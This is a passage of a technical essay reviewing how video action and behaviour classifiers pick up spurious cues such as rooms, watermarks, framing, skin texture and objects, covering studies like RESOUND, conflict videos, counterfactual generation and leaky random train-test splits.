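L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

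where σ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The other half is the same with clips and captions swapped. The loss is low when each clip is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. If only one caption in the batch mentions billiards, a billiard table is enough to identify the right clip, whether or not the woman is playing.

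For retrieval, relying on the room isn't necessarily a mistake, because a caption that names the club partly describes the club. It becomes a problem when an engineer reuses the model's features to recognise the behaviour itself in other places.

After further training on WebVid and a collection of captioned images, Bain and colleagues' model beat earlier systems at retrieving clips from YouTube, Flickr and films. So features learned partly from stock footage can be useful for other kinds of video. But the test was to match clips with descriptions, and descriptions of YouTube clips can name places too. A model could do well and still confuse someone holding a billiard cue with someone playing.

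Watermarks are a clear example of an unwanted feature that models learn from stock footage. *Make Pixels Dance* (2023), a paper on generating video from text and images, reports that training on WebVid's watermarked clips caused a watermark to appear in every video its model generated. Adding a modest proportion of training data from a second dataset fixed this, as long as the images given to the model had no watermark. *VideoBooth* (2023) describes the same problem in another generator and solves it by adding six blocks of layers near the end of the network and training them on clips without watermarks.

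A generator has to reproduce what its training clips look like, so it will learn the watermark. A classifier only has to choose between classes, and the watermark can't help it do that if every clip carries the same one. The documentation page *WebVid Dataset* states that the retrieval model still reached top performance with the watermarks left in, and that its makers hadn't tested other tasks. It also warns that the watermarks could slightly bias or degrade features extracted from the clips by CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text.

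A classifier could use the watermark to predict the label if only some classes had it. If an engineer took "stressed employee" clips from Shutterstock previews and "calm employee" clips from recorded video calls, the watermark would identify the label every time. The source tag on the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC worked in much the same way. Removing the watermark wouldn't be enough in the office example, because stock clips and video calls also differ in lighting, camera and sharpness.

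### When each label has its own source

Bohacek and Farid (2024) faced this problem in *Human Action CLIPs* when they built a detector for AI-generated video. Their labels were "real" and "generated" rather than behaviours, but the same difficulty arose because the two kinds of clip necessarily have different origins. They used seven text-to-video models to generate 3,100 clips of 100 everyday actions, such as dancing, folding laundry and working on a laptop. For the real class, they took 100 clips from the stock library Pexels, matched to the same actions. Without this matching, the detector might have learned to associate laundry with real video and dancing with generated video.

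The detector uses CLIP to extract features from each frame, labels each frame with a linear classifier, and gives the clip the majority label. Its accuracy on held-out clips, averaged over the two classes, was 97.0%. Bohacek and Farid put all clips of each action in either the training set or the test set, so the detector couldn't succeed by memorising particular actions.

Matching clips by action doesn't remove everything else that the Pexels clips have in common. The real clips average about 17 seconds and the generated ones 6. A detector that labels single frames can't use length directly, but it could use fine detail. When Bohacek and Farid reduced the clips to a quarter of their original resolution, the detector's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 72.8%, and at a tenth it was 51.0%, about the level of guessing. They conclude that some small-scale features matter. Those features could be traces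 left by the generators, or they could come from the cameras and editing behind the Pexels clips.

Several of their tests can't distinguish between these explanations. When they left one generator out of training and tested on its clips, accuracy was between 91.9% and 96.7%, but the real clips still came from Pexels. The detector also classified 97.1% of 100 generated videos without people as generated. They take this as a sign that it had learned something about generated video in general, but the test included no real clips, so a detector that labelled any unfamiliar clip "generated" would have scored 100%.

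A test on webcam recordings suggests that the detector may have been doing something like that. The 200 recordings show people sitting at a computer and answering questions. Half were authentic, and half had a face or mouth altered by software. The detector classified 93.1% of the altered videos correctly but only 15.2% of the authentic ones, so it labelled most real people "generated". (The two rates average about 54%, but the paper gives 55.8%, so one of the figures is slightly off.) Bohacek and Farid find the poor result unsurprising because everything except the face is authentic even in the altered videos. That would explain why a detector mistook altered videos for real ones, but this detector mostly made the opposite error.

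A detector that had learned to equate "real" with "looks like Pexels" would make this kind of error. But the webcam clips also show a person talking instead of moving about, and that difference in activity could also explain it. The detector also labelled about 61% of clips from a dataset of computer-game footage as real, and those presumably look nothing like Pexels either. So it's unclear what the detector learned, but it clearly wasn't a general difference between real and generated video. A more convincing experiment would use real clips from several sources and test on a source left out of training.

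### Staged clips that share a room

Footage can be staged without tying a behaviour to a place, as in STAIR Actions, a collection of 102,462 clips of 100 everyday actions. About half the clips come from YouTube. Crowd workers filmed the rest, preferably at home, after receiving the name of an action to perform.

Yoshikawa and colleagues describe the commissioned clips as more or less staged performances. The action is always in the centre, with a clear beginning and end, whereas in the YouTube clips it is sometimes hard to see. In many of the commissioned clips, one person repeats an action with a different camera angle, distance or clothes, much as a stock contributor might film several takes. But the workers also performed many different actions in the same place, so Yoshikawa and colleagues conclude that place is not correlated with action in these clips.

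In the office example, this would mean asking each contributor to film both a stressed and a calm employee in the same room. With equal numbers of takes, the room would not predict whether the employee was stressed, even if every contributor owned a glass-walled office. Some labels in STAIR Actions form similar pairs, such as sitting down and standing up, or entering and leaving a room. Yoshikawa and colleagues point out that a single frame is not enough to distinguish the two actions in such a pair.

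Their claim about place is an observation, not a measurement, and it is probably too strong. They list 10 of the 100 actions as related to the kitchen and 8 as related to the washroom, and few people shave in several different rooms.

The results also suggest that single frames in STAIR Actions carry a lot of information. A network that used one frame at a time reached 70.4% accuracy, and one that used only movement reached 54.1%. On UCF-101 the movement network did better, with 83.7% against 73.0%. The useful information in a frame could be a toothbrush or a posture instead of a room. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the single-frame network was trained first on a large set of photographs and the movement network was trained from scratch. Yoshikawa and colleagues divided the clips between training and validation at random, so the same person in the same room could appear in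 both.

The commissioned clips may contain another cue. Yoshikawa and colleagues asked workers to place a paper sign reading "Stair Lab" somewhere in the scene, to stop them from submitting extracts from films. They commissioned clips for actions that people rarely tag on YouTube, such as entering a room, while actions such as cooking and playing the guitar were easy to find there. This suggests that the proportion of commissioned clips differs between actions. If so, a classifier could use the sign to help predict the label, though the clue would be weak because it only narrows the choice to the actions that workers filmed. Yoshikawa and colleagues did not test whether their networks used the sign.

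The choice of room matters more than the acting, at least for this kind of error. If a producer staged every behaviour in every room, the resulting stock clips could link behaviour to setting less strongly than YouTube clips do. But buyers of ordinary stock footage want a convincing picture of a theme, so a contributor has little reason to film a relaxed employee in the room that best suggests stress.

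Companies already sell stock clips as training data. Wirestock's marketing page *Stock Video Dataset* offers more than two million of them for training models in recognition and other tasks, and advertises them as "Real-Life Scenarios". None of the studies above trained a classifier to recognise a behaviour from staged stock clips and then tested it on people who weren't acting. The webcam test comes closest, but it tested a detector of generated video. These studies therefore don't measure how much accuracy a classifier of stressed employees would lose between a stock library and a real office.

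## Why does training settle on the setting instead of the behaviour?

A network may learn to label clips by the room because the room predicts the label better than the network's reading of the person does, so following the room gives the fewest training errors. But networks can also rely on an easy cue even when the behaviour is perfectly clear, and researchers have suggested several reasons why. Their evidence comes from still images and research video datasets, not from staged stock clips.

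### When following the room is the best rule

In the office example, the room agrees with the label in 95% of the training clips. Suppose that the network can also read the person's behaviour, and that this reading agrees with the label in 80% of clips. Suppose too that the two labels are equally common and that, among clips with the same label, errors in the reading have nothing to do with the room. The best way to combine the cues is then to add their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that each cue is right:

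room: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

behaviour: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

A cue counts as positive if it points to "stressed" and negative if it points to "calm", and the sign of the total gives the label. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the room determines the label whenever the two cues disagree. This is sensible in the training data, where the room gives the correct label and the reading the wrong one in 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of clips, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%. When the cues disagree, the room is therefore correct with probability 0.19 / 0.23 = 0.83.

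This classifier labels every clip as the room rule does and scores 95%. In a workplace where the room is unrelated to stress, it scores 50%, while a classifier that used only behaviour would score 80%.

Training still rewards the network for using the behaviour. Average cross-entropy falls from 0.199 with the room alone to 0.160 with both cues, because the network can be more confident when the cues agree and less confident when they don't.

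But none of the labels change, so evidence that a network has learned something about the behaviour doesn't show that the behaviour ever determines a label.

In the example, every reading of behaviour is equally reliable. In real clips reliability varies, and a few people might look so stressed that the log-odds from their behaviour exceed 2.94 and outweigh the room. If the reading were right in more than 95% of clips, the best rule would follow the behaviour whenever the two disagreed.

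### Measuring how much the setting gives away

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a way to measure how far a dataset lets a classifier succeed with the wrong kind of information. They call it representation bias:

B(D, φ) = ln [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

Here φ is a representation, such as features from a network that recognises places. M(D, φ) is the best accuracy that any classifier using only φ can reach on dataset D, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of zero means φ is no better than guessing. On UCF-101, place features gave 59.7% accuracy and guessing gave 1.0%, so Choi and colleagues calculate a bias of ln(59.7 / 1.0) = 4.09.

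*RESOUND* covers eight video datasets, using three networks trained on photographs to recognise objects, places and attributes of people. The table shows some of the results for places, with scores converted back into approximate accuracies. KTH is an early, small collection with controlled backgrounds, and Diving48 contains 48 kinds of competitive dive. The last row is the invented office example.

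| Dataset | Labels | Bias towards places | Highest possible bias | Accuracy from places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.26 | 3.87 | 7% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 3.96 | 5.99 | 13% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 4.09 | 4.62 | 60% |
| KTH | 6 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 67% |
| Office example | 2 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 95% |

The office example has the lowest bias in the table even though the room almost determines the label. With two labels, a perfect classifier is only twice as accurate as guessing, so the score can't exceed ln 2. This limit depends on the number of labels, which makes comparisons between datasets misleading. *RESOUND* describes Kinetics as the most biased of the eight datasets, but object features give only about 23% accuracy on it, compared with about 75% on UCF-101.

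Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, corrected this by measuring the share of the uncertainty about the label that a representation removes:

B = 1 − R / H

R is the lowest average cross-entropy a classifier using the representation can reach, and H is the entropy of the labels, which is the cross-entropy of guessing from label frequencies alone. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 − 0.199 / 0.693 = 0.71 for the office example and 0 for the version with balanced rooms.

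Place features may also respond to people, which probably explains how they correctly classify 67% of the actions in KTH despite its controlled backgrounds. Neither formula corrects for this, and both describe the dataset, not a trained network.

### Recognising actions without the person

In an early experiment, described in *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) took a network trained on ordinary UCF-101 clips and blacked out the centre of every test frame, where the person usually is. They also tried the reverse, keeping only the centre. The network had one stream for the frames and another for optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between frames. They did not retrain it for either condition.

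| Test clips | Frames only | Optical flow only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 74.86% | 80.33% | 84.30% |
| Centre blacked out | 45.33% | 26.80% | 47.42% |
| Centre only | 51.26% | 40.50% | 56.91% |

With the centre of the frames missing, the network kept more than half of its accuracy, mostly from the frames' appearance. So it had learned a good deal about the person's surroundings, even though it never had to classify videos without the person during training.

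The 47.42% is a rough figure because the mask didn't follow the person. He and colleagues count 1,114 of the 3,783 test clips as only partly without a human, so some of the accuracy may come from visible arms and legs. But the network had never seen a large black patch in training, which probably lowered its accuracy in both conditions. The experiment also can't show whether the person or the background would decide the label in an unmasked frame if they suggested different actions. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but in 2025 Zhou and colleagues still found background bias in every type of model they tested.

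### The easier cue comes first

If the network could recognise the behaviour perfectly, the best rule for the office clips would not depend on the room. Training doesn't always find the best rule, partly because networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, or instead of them, which is called simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2020. They made images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference to the answer. Larger networks and several standard training methods didn't change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts the experiment and finds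 that networks trained on this task do encode the vehicle, even though it doesn't affect their answers.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, followed the process during training on the Waterbirds images. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they gave the network the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. For land birds on land, the scores from the background settled much sooner than those from the bird. They also prove that, in a simplified model of a very wide network, the spurious cue dominates early training if

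βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where α is the share of examples in which the cue matches the label, and βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious cue and the real feature. With α at 0.95, as in the office example, the room needs to be only about 11% stronger than the behaviour. With α at 0.75, it needs to be twice as strong, and with α at 0.5 no strength is enough. The proof leaves "strength" without a strict definition, so an engineer can't use it to calculate whether a glass wall is stronger than a worried face.

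The idea that video networks learn static cues first is still a conjecture. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) tracked two networks during training on three video datasets, and both learned most of their static and most of their motion information in the first half of training. The dataset mattered too. On Something-Something, where many labels share the same objects and differ in movement, one of the networks soon encoded more motion than static information.

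Static cues aren't always the easier ones. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), a video network learned to distinguish three-pointers from free throws in basketball, and heatmaps suggested that it used the movement of the shot. When the task was to identify the player, the same type of network relied more on static appearance. This fits the idea that a network uses whatever separates the labels most easily.

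The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares training algorithms on digit images with an added pixel that reveals the label. The standard algorithm's bias toward the dominant feature helped when the pixel was faint, because the dominant feature was then the digit. When the pixel was bright, this bias did harm, and Muon, which learns the features more evenly, did better.

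### Few clips contradict the room

Once a network has learned the room rule, most clips give it little reason to learn anything else. With cross-entropy, the pressure that a clip puts on the network's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. At the start of training p is about 0.5, so the 1,000 office clips together exert a pressure of 500 towards any feature that always matches the label. After the network has learned to follow the room with 95% confidence, the total is

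950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95

The pressure to learn the behaviour has fallen by about four-fifths, and half of what remains comes from 50 clips. A large network might fit those clips by memorising them. If all 25 clips of stressed people at home are takes from one shoot, the network only has to memorise one home. This last step is a conjecture for stock footage, based on how contributors could produce such clips.

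More data can help if it includes more exceptions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares learning to compressing the labels into as short a message as possible. The message has to describe a rule and then correct its errors. For the room rule, the corrections take about 0.29 bits per clip, or 286 bits for 1,000 clips and 28,600 bits for 100,000. A perfect rule for reading behaviour needs no corrections but has a longer description, so it makes the total message shorter only when the dataset is large enough. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched from simple to complex features as the dataset grew on a partly artificial benchmark.

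Li and Vasconcelos are more pessimistic, arguing that more data from the same biased source only encourages the network to rely on the bias. The two views are compatible if they concern different data. When the room matches the label in every clip, another 100,000 such clips add no exceptions, so predicting the label from the room still works for all of them.

Li and Vasconcelos also tested real video, ranking clips by how easily a classifier could label them from single frames and training a network on the hardest quarter. They measured the network's sensitivity to the order of events by how far its features changed when a clip ran backwards. The network trained on the hardest quarter of HMDB51, a collection drawn largely from films, scored 2.31, compared with 2.08 for a random quarter and 2.04 for the full dataset. The hardest quarter also scored higher than a random quarter for UCF-101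 (1.96 against 1.78) and Kinetics (3.83 against 3.59). These results suggest that removing clips that are easy to label from single frames leads networks to learn more about movement, although sensitivity to order isn't the same as recognising the behaviour.

### Networks that start from photographs

Many video networks start with weights learned from photographs. One method turns an image filter into a video filter by copying it once for each frame. Since the copies are identical, the filter's output is the same whether the frames run forwards or backwards. The network therefore starts with features for recognising objects and places, but it can only learn features for the direction of a movement from later training on video.

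This gives static cues a head start, but how much it contributes to the final reliance on them is less clear. Li and colleagues (2022) found that pretraining on large video datasets reduced static bias, while models trained on images and text remained vulnerable to it. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) similarly reports that CLIP-based models did worse on Kinetics with the background masked. Neither result comes from comparing the same network with and without pretraining on photographs, which would be the most direct test.

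Li and Vasconcelos compared how much accuracy three networks lost when the easy static clips were removed. A network that processed frames separately and was pretrained only on photographs lost an average of 19.8 percentage points. One with filters spanning several frames, pretrained on both photographs and Kinetics, lost an average of 11.6 points. Either the design or the extra video training could explain the difference.

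### Too few frames to show the movement

If software samples eight evenly spaced frames from an 18-second clip, the average length in WebVid, the frames are more than two seconds apart. A sigh or a hand across the face can happen between frames, but the room appears in all eight.

Some actions need more frames. *RESOUND* reports that one network's accuracy on Diving48 rose from 11.51% with 8 frames to 27.60% with 64. *FineGym* (2020), which introduced a dataset of gymnastics clips, found that accuracy kept rising up to 12 frames, about 30% of the total, whereas a few frames had been enough on earlier datasets. These results show that sampling too few frames can miss the behaviour, but they do not show that a network then relies on the setting.

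*Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* comes closer to testing that. It compares a network that takes every eighth frame with one that takes every second frame over the same stretch of video. After training on Kinetics, 38.4% of the first network's final layer encoded static information and 21.4% encoded motion. In the network with denser sampling, the figures were 30.9% and 27.3%. The networks also differ in design, so sampling may explain only part of the difference.

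Extra frames help little if the labels don't depend on them. *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (2022) found that accuracy on Kinetics levelled off at around 8 frames. According to *Action recognition with spatial-temporal discriminative filter banks* (2019), a network that processes frames separately is competitive on Kinetics but not on Something-Something, where the order of events matters.

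*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) says that networks able to capture movement still rely mainly on static cues. Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested a transformer on 32 Kinetics actions that people find hard to recognise when the frames are out of order. The transformer kept 77% of its original accuracy when the person was painted out. It always received eight frames per clip, so the result can't show whether more frames would make it rely less on the background.

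## Which cues other than the background can stand in for the label?

If the office were removed from every clip of a stressed employee, the clips would still differ from others in the person's clothes, laptop and movements, and in the camera's distance. Any of these could predict the label. Researchers have tested some of these cues with edited research videos and computer-rendered people, and journalists have tested one commercial product. None of these tests used stock clips, and there is better evidence on objects than on clothing or production style.

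### A still person beside a moving one

Clothes move with the wearer, so an experimenter can't easily replace them without changing the movement. Li and colleagues got around this by adding a second person to the clip. They took test clips from three research collections, cut out the moving person and placed them on a striped background. Then they cut out a person from a single frame of a clip showing a different action and pasted this still figure beside the moving person in every frame. In one example, someone swings a golf club next to a motionless tennis player. The result is a conflict video, a test clip in which the behaviour points to one label and another cue points to a different one. The correct label is the moving person's action.

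The table gives the accuracy of Swin-T, a small video transformer. For the last column, the network only had to choose between the two actions in the clip.

| Collection | Unedited clips | Moving person on stripes | Still person added | Choice between the two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 73.95% | 44.75% | 25.25% | 72.83% |
| UCF-101 | 96.21% | 54.94% | 44.65% | 81.94% |
| HMDB51 | 73.92% | 41.41% | 36.58% | 85.03% |

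The still person lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on Kinetics, 10.3 on UCF-101 and 4.8 on HMDB51. Some of this drop may be due to clutter, because an extra figure makes the picture harder to interpret whatever it is doing. A control clip with a meaningless shape in the same place would have helped separate the two effects.

The last column is more direct, but random guessing could also explain its figures. On Kinetics, the network chose the still person's action in 27% of clips. A network that recognised the moving person's action in 45% of clips and guessed at random between the two actions in the rest would choose the still person's action about as often. A better comparison is the same network trained with StillMix, a method that discourages reliance on still frames. That version recognised the moving person's action on stripes about as often (46.05%), but chose the still person's action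 in only 14% of clips. So the still person's appearance probably caused nearly half of the original network's wrong choices.

"Appearance" here includes posture and equipment as well as clothes. A frozen tennis player has a racket and may be in the middle of a serve, so the experiment can't show that clothing alone would mislead a network. One could also argue that such a clip does show tennis.

A network that was more accurate on ordinary clips was no better at ignoring the still figure. UniFormerV2, a larger network that starts from CLIP's weights, scored 82.94% on unedited HMDB51 clips, nine points more than Swin-T, but 34.10% on the conflict videos, slightly less than Swin-T. Li and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's pretraining on images.

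### The same movement with a different skin tone

Rendered people can repeat a movement exactly, unlike actors. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered 8,400 clips, covering every combination of 20 actions, 10 versions of each action, 7 skin textures, 2 camera distances and 3 backgrounds. They tested five networks trained on Kinetics and dropped two that did little better than guessing on the rendered clips. The other three were MViT (a transformer), SlowFast (a convolutional network that processes each clip at two frame rates) and TC-CLIP (based on CLIP).

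For the skin-tone test, they gave each action the camera distance and background that worked best for it, and then changed only the skin. They measured how often the label changed between two skin textures s₁ and s₂:

D(s₁, s₂) = (1/N) Σ [yᵢ(s₁) ≠ yᵢ(s₂)]

where N is the number of movements, yᵢ(s) is the network's label for movement i with texture s, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ. In one case, a network labelled a lighter-skinned figure's cartwheel correctly, but labelled the identical movement "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had darker skin. TC-CLIP was the most accurate of the three networks on the rendered clips, and it also changed its label most often.

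These changes must come from the skin texture, because nothing else in the clip differed. But the rate counts every change of label, including a change from one wrong label to another, so it doesn't show that accuracy is lower for darker skin. The test also lacks a comparison with a harmless change of similar size, such as a different shirt colour, and almost any small change might alter the label of a borderline clip.

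Băltărețu and colleagues also tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused more changes than others. Several pairs seemed to, but almost none did after correction for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a few false alarms are likely, because seven textures make 21 pairs for each network. They claim "systematic errors across groups" in their abstract, which is more than these results support.

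They did not test clothing separately. As an illustration, they suggest that a network might associate a Hawaiian shirt with drinking a cocktail.

### Framing and other production choices

The two camera distances provide some evidence on production style. The near camera, about one metre away, showed the person from the waist up, and the far camera, about six metres away, showed the whole body. Networks were worse at recognising cartwheels, jogging and yoga up close, but better at recognising drinking and crying. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because arms and legs leave the frame in a close-up and less of the movement is visible.

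The background also affected accuracy more for some actions than for others. The networks recognised jogging and cartwheels about as well in an autumn park as in a grey plaza or a stadium, but their accuracy on golf and celebrating varied a lot between these backgrounds. The park made the networks more likely to predict a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing.

Framing becomes a spurious cue when it differs between labels. In the office example, suppose contributors film 400 of the 500 stressed employees in close-up, to show their faces, but only 100 of the 500 calm ones. A rule that labels every close-up "stressed" and every other clip "calm" would be right for 80% of the clips. The rule would still work if an engineer balanced the rooms across labels, and a test that only swapped the rooms wouldn't reveal it.

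Lighting, resolution and watermarks could stand in for the label in the same way. In still images, a source tag on horse photographs is known to have done so, but there is little comparable evidence for classifiers of behaviour. Băltărețu and colleagues kept the lighting uniform, so their clips can't show whether a dim room would change the label a classifier assigns.

### Glasses and a bookshelf in a job interview

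Retorio, a Munich startup, sells software that analyses video recordings of job applicants. On its product page, *Video recruitment done right*, the company invites employers to "Hire for personality & behavior". In 2021, journalists at the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested how an applicant's appearance and surroundings affected the software's assessments. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, wearing glasses could change the personality assessment, and a bookshelf behind the speaker could improve an applicant's chances. An article excerpted on downes.ca also reports that the assessments differed with the video background and with accessories such as glasses.

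The bookshelf may be the cleaner test, because an experimenter can add a fake one to the background of a single recording. An applicant who puts on glasses and answers again will speak and move a little differently, so part of any change in the score could come from the performance. Several recordings with glasses and several without would show how much the score varies even when the applicant's appearance stays the same.

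Whether the bookshelf is a spurious cue depends on what the labels mean. If the software learned from people's impressions of speakers, and people think better of someone who sits in front of books, it would predict those impressions correctly even if owning books has nothing to do with being good at the job. More recordings with the same kind of label wouldn't fix this. Stock footage has a similar problem, since a title such as "stressed employee" describes the impression a contributor wanted to create.

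### When the object decides the verb

A single frame can show a drawer, but usually not whether someone is opening or closing it. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that name both the verb and the object in a clip. The test clips include verb-object pairs that never occur in training, although each verb and each object appears there separately. If nearly all the training clips with a drawer show someone closing it, a network can learn to answer "closing" whenever it detects a drawer.

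Ahn and colleagues first tested whether verbs or objects are easier to learn. They trained a transformer from scratch on clips showing all 100 combinations of ten verbs and ten objects, balanced so that the object gave no clue to the verb. The transformer learned the objects faster than the verbs and recognised them more accurately. The team then trained a CLIP-based network on clips in which each verb came with a particular object, and tested it on clips that broke these pairings. The network still recognised the objects well, but its accuracy on verbs was below chance.

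A network that had not learned the verbs would score at about chance. To score lower, it has to pick wrong verbs consistently, which happens if it predicts the verb from the object. A network without CLIP's pretraining showed the same tendency, so the pretraining can't be the whole explanation. However, the training set was an extreme case.

Ordinary collections are less lopsided. Sth-com is a set of 79,000 clips from Something-Something, with 161 verbs and 248 objects, and it covers 12.8% of the possible pairs. To measure how far a network falls back on familiar pairs, Ahn and colleagues took the test clips with new pairs and calculated the false seen prediction ratio:

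FSP = wrong answers that are pairs from training / all wrong answers

A second ratio, false co-occurrence prediction, counts only answers that are frequent pairs, meaning pairs with more training clips than one standard deviation above the mean. When Ahn and colleagues ran C2C, an existing method, on CLIP, the first ratio rose from 53% to 63% during training and the second rose from 26% to 29%. These errors most often combined the right object with the wrong verb.

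Both ratios are shares of the errors, so they can rise because the network stops making other kinds of mistake. Familiar pairs are also likely to be more plausible, so a sensible guess would often be one of them. It helps to look at C2C's accuracy as well, both on Sth-com and on EK100-com, a collection of kitchen videos filmed from the camera wearer's viewpoint.

| Collection | Verb, familiar pairs | Verb, new pairs | Object, familiar pairs | Object, new pairs |
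|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sth-com | 63.60% | 54.36% | 67.72% | 56.10% |
| EK100-com | 65.52% | 49.57% | 56.54% | 46.99% |

Verb accuracy fell more than object accuracy on EK100-com, as expected if the network uses the object to choose the verb. On Sth-com, object accuracy fell slightly more. The network may favour familiar pairs, guessing the object from the verb as well as the verb from the object, or the new pairs may just be harder to recognise. An accuracy of 54% with 161 verbs is far above chance, so the object alone can't usually be determining the verb.

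A third diagnostic compares the network's accuracy on whole pairs with the accuracy it would have if its verb and object errors were independent:

gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on verbs × accuracy on objects)

On Sth-com, C2C's gap is 3.24 points for familiar pairs (46.31% − (63.60% × 67.72%)) and −0.42 points for new pairs. The network therefore gains something from earlier exposure to a pair.

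Ahn and colleagues also compared the features C2C uses for the verb when a clip runs forwards and backwards. The features had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Some actions look much the same in reverse, but opening a drawer becomes closing it, and C2C often confused such opposites.

In *InstrAction* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model has to pick the right caption for each of 2,000 cooking clips from ten that mention the same objects but describe different actions, so the objects alone don't identify the answer. A model that recognised only the eggs in a clip would be right 10% of the time. It could beat 10% without using the video if some of the altered captions describe things that people rarely do with eggs.

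### Stepping back as "kicking"

Pasting in a tennis player or changing the skin tone tests a cue that the experimenter already suspects. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find cues that nobody has thought of. The method generates a counterfactual video, which is a real clip changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label chosen by the experimenter. The experimenter then watches the video to find out what changed.

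The classifier was a video transformer that Wang and colleagues had trained to recognise the 60 actions in NTU RGB+D, a research collection. To make the new videos they used a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns random noise into a video over several steps. Theirs takes a picture as the first frame. With that picture fixed, the rest of the video depends only on the noise, so different noise makes the same person do different things in the same room. The procedure searches for the right noise:

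1. Fine-tune the generator on the classifier's training clips, with one neutral text prompt for all of them, so that the wording gives no hint of an action.
2. Give the generator the first frame of a real clip, and adjust the noise until the generated video resembles the rest of that clip.
3. Run the classifier on the generated video and calculate the error for the target label, such as "kicking".
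4. Trace the error back through the classifier and the generator to find which small change in the noise would reduce it. Make that change and repeat from step 3.

In steps 3 and 4, the quantity to minimise is

L = −log p(target) + λS

where p(target) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, S measures how far the colour statistics of the generated video differ from those of the original, and λ sets the weight of S. Since S takes no account of where things are in the frame, people can move without raising it. Without this term, the picture quality became much worse.

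The generator is meant to keep the changes meaningful. A simpler method alters the pixels directly. With a facial emotion classifier, it changed the label every time while leaving the frames almost identical, but the changes looked like noise, so they didn't reveal what the classifier relied on.

When the target was "kicking", the generated videos consistently showed someone stepping backwards and nobody kicking. Wang and colleagues found that many training clips with that label show two people, one who kicks and one who steps back to dodge. The classifier had learned to treat the dodge as kicking.

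A test with frozen frames could miss this cue, because one frame doesn't show which way a person is moving. Removing the background wouldn't help either, since both people would stay in the picture.

The generated videos show that stepping back can be enough to produce the label, but not that the classifier misses real kicks or how often it mislabels real people who step back. An engineer could check both by testing it on clips of people kicking a punchbag and clips of people backing away from something harmless. The classifier's overall accuracy was only 54.2%, so some errors on such clips would have other causes. The generator may also have influenced the result, because it was trained on the same clips and a step backwards may have been easier for it to produce than a kick.

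Fixing the first frame limits what the method can find. In the office example, it might reveal that a classifier treats rubbing one's eyes as stress, but it couldn't test the effect of the glass walls, which would be in every version of the clip. The search takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor for a four-second video. It also needs access to the classifier's internal calculations, which journalists testing a commercial product don't normally have.

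## Why can a held-out test miss the shortcut?

The clips in a held-out test are new to the network, but they can still show rooms and people from its training clips. Engineers often choose the test clips at random. If a contributor filmed 25 takes in one office, randomly choosing one clip in five puts about 5 takes in the test and leaves about 20 in training. A network that recognises the office can then label the test takes correctly without recognising stress, which raises its test score. Lan and colleagues found the same overlap in the UCF Sports dataset.

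A network could also have learned to associate offices in general with stress, without memorising any particular one. Testing on new locations exposes memorised rooms but can miss this broader association. The measurements below come from YouTube clips, wildlife cameras and a few other research datasets, not from staged stock clips.

### Takes from the same video

In *UCF101*, Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) divided the clips of each action in the UCF-101 dataset into 25 groups of 4 to 7 clips that share features such as the background or actors. They recommended testing on one group at a time and training on the other 24. According to the dataset's official page, CRCV's *UCF101*, the clips in a group come from a single long video, so using the same group in both training and test "would give high performance". The dataset's three standard splits keep each group entirely in training or entirely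 in test, according to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016).

Suppose an engineer ignores the groups and puts a random 70% of the clips in training. For a test clip from a group of four, the chance that none of the other three clips is in training is about 0.3³, or 2.7%. For a group of seven, it is 0.3⁶, or less than 0.1%. Almost every test clip would have a clip from the same group in training.

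Engineers still split clips at random. In *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis*, Rahaman and Rahman (2026) used UCF50, the 50-action predecessor of UCF-101, and randomly assigned 70% of each action's clips to training. A network that received only the middle frame of each clip scored 95.81% on the test clips, compared with 59.99% for one that received only optical flow. They suggest that the first score reflects how well features learned from photographs generalise. That probably explains part of the score, but the split they describe balances the actions without keeping groups of related clips together, so many test frames may look nearly identical to training frames. Repeating the test with whole groups held out would show how much this similarity raises the score.

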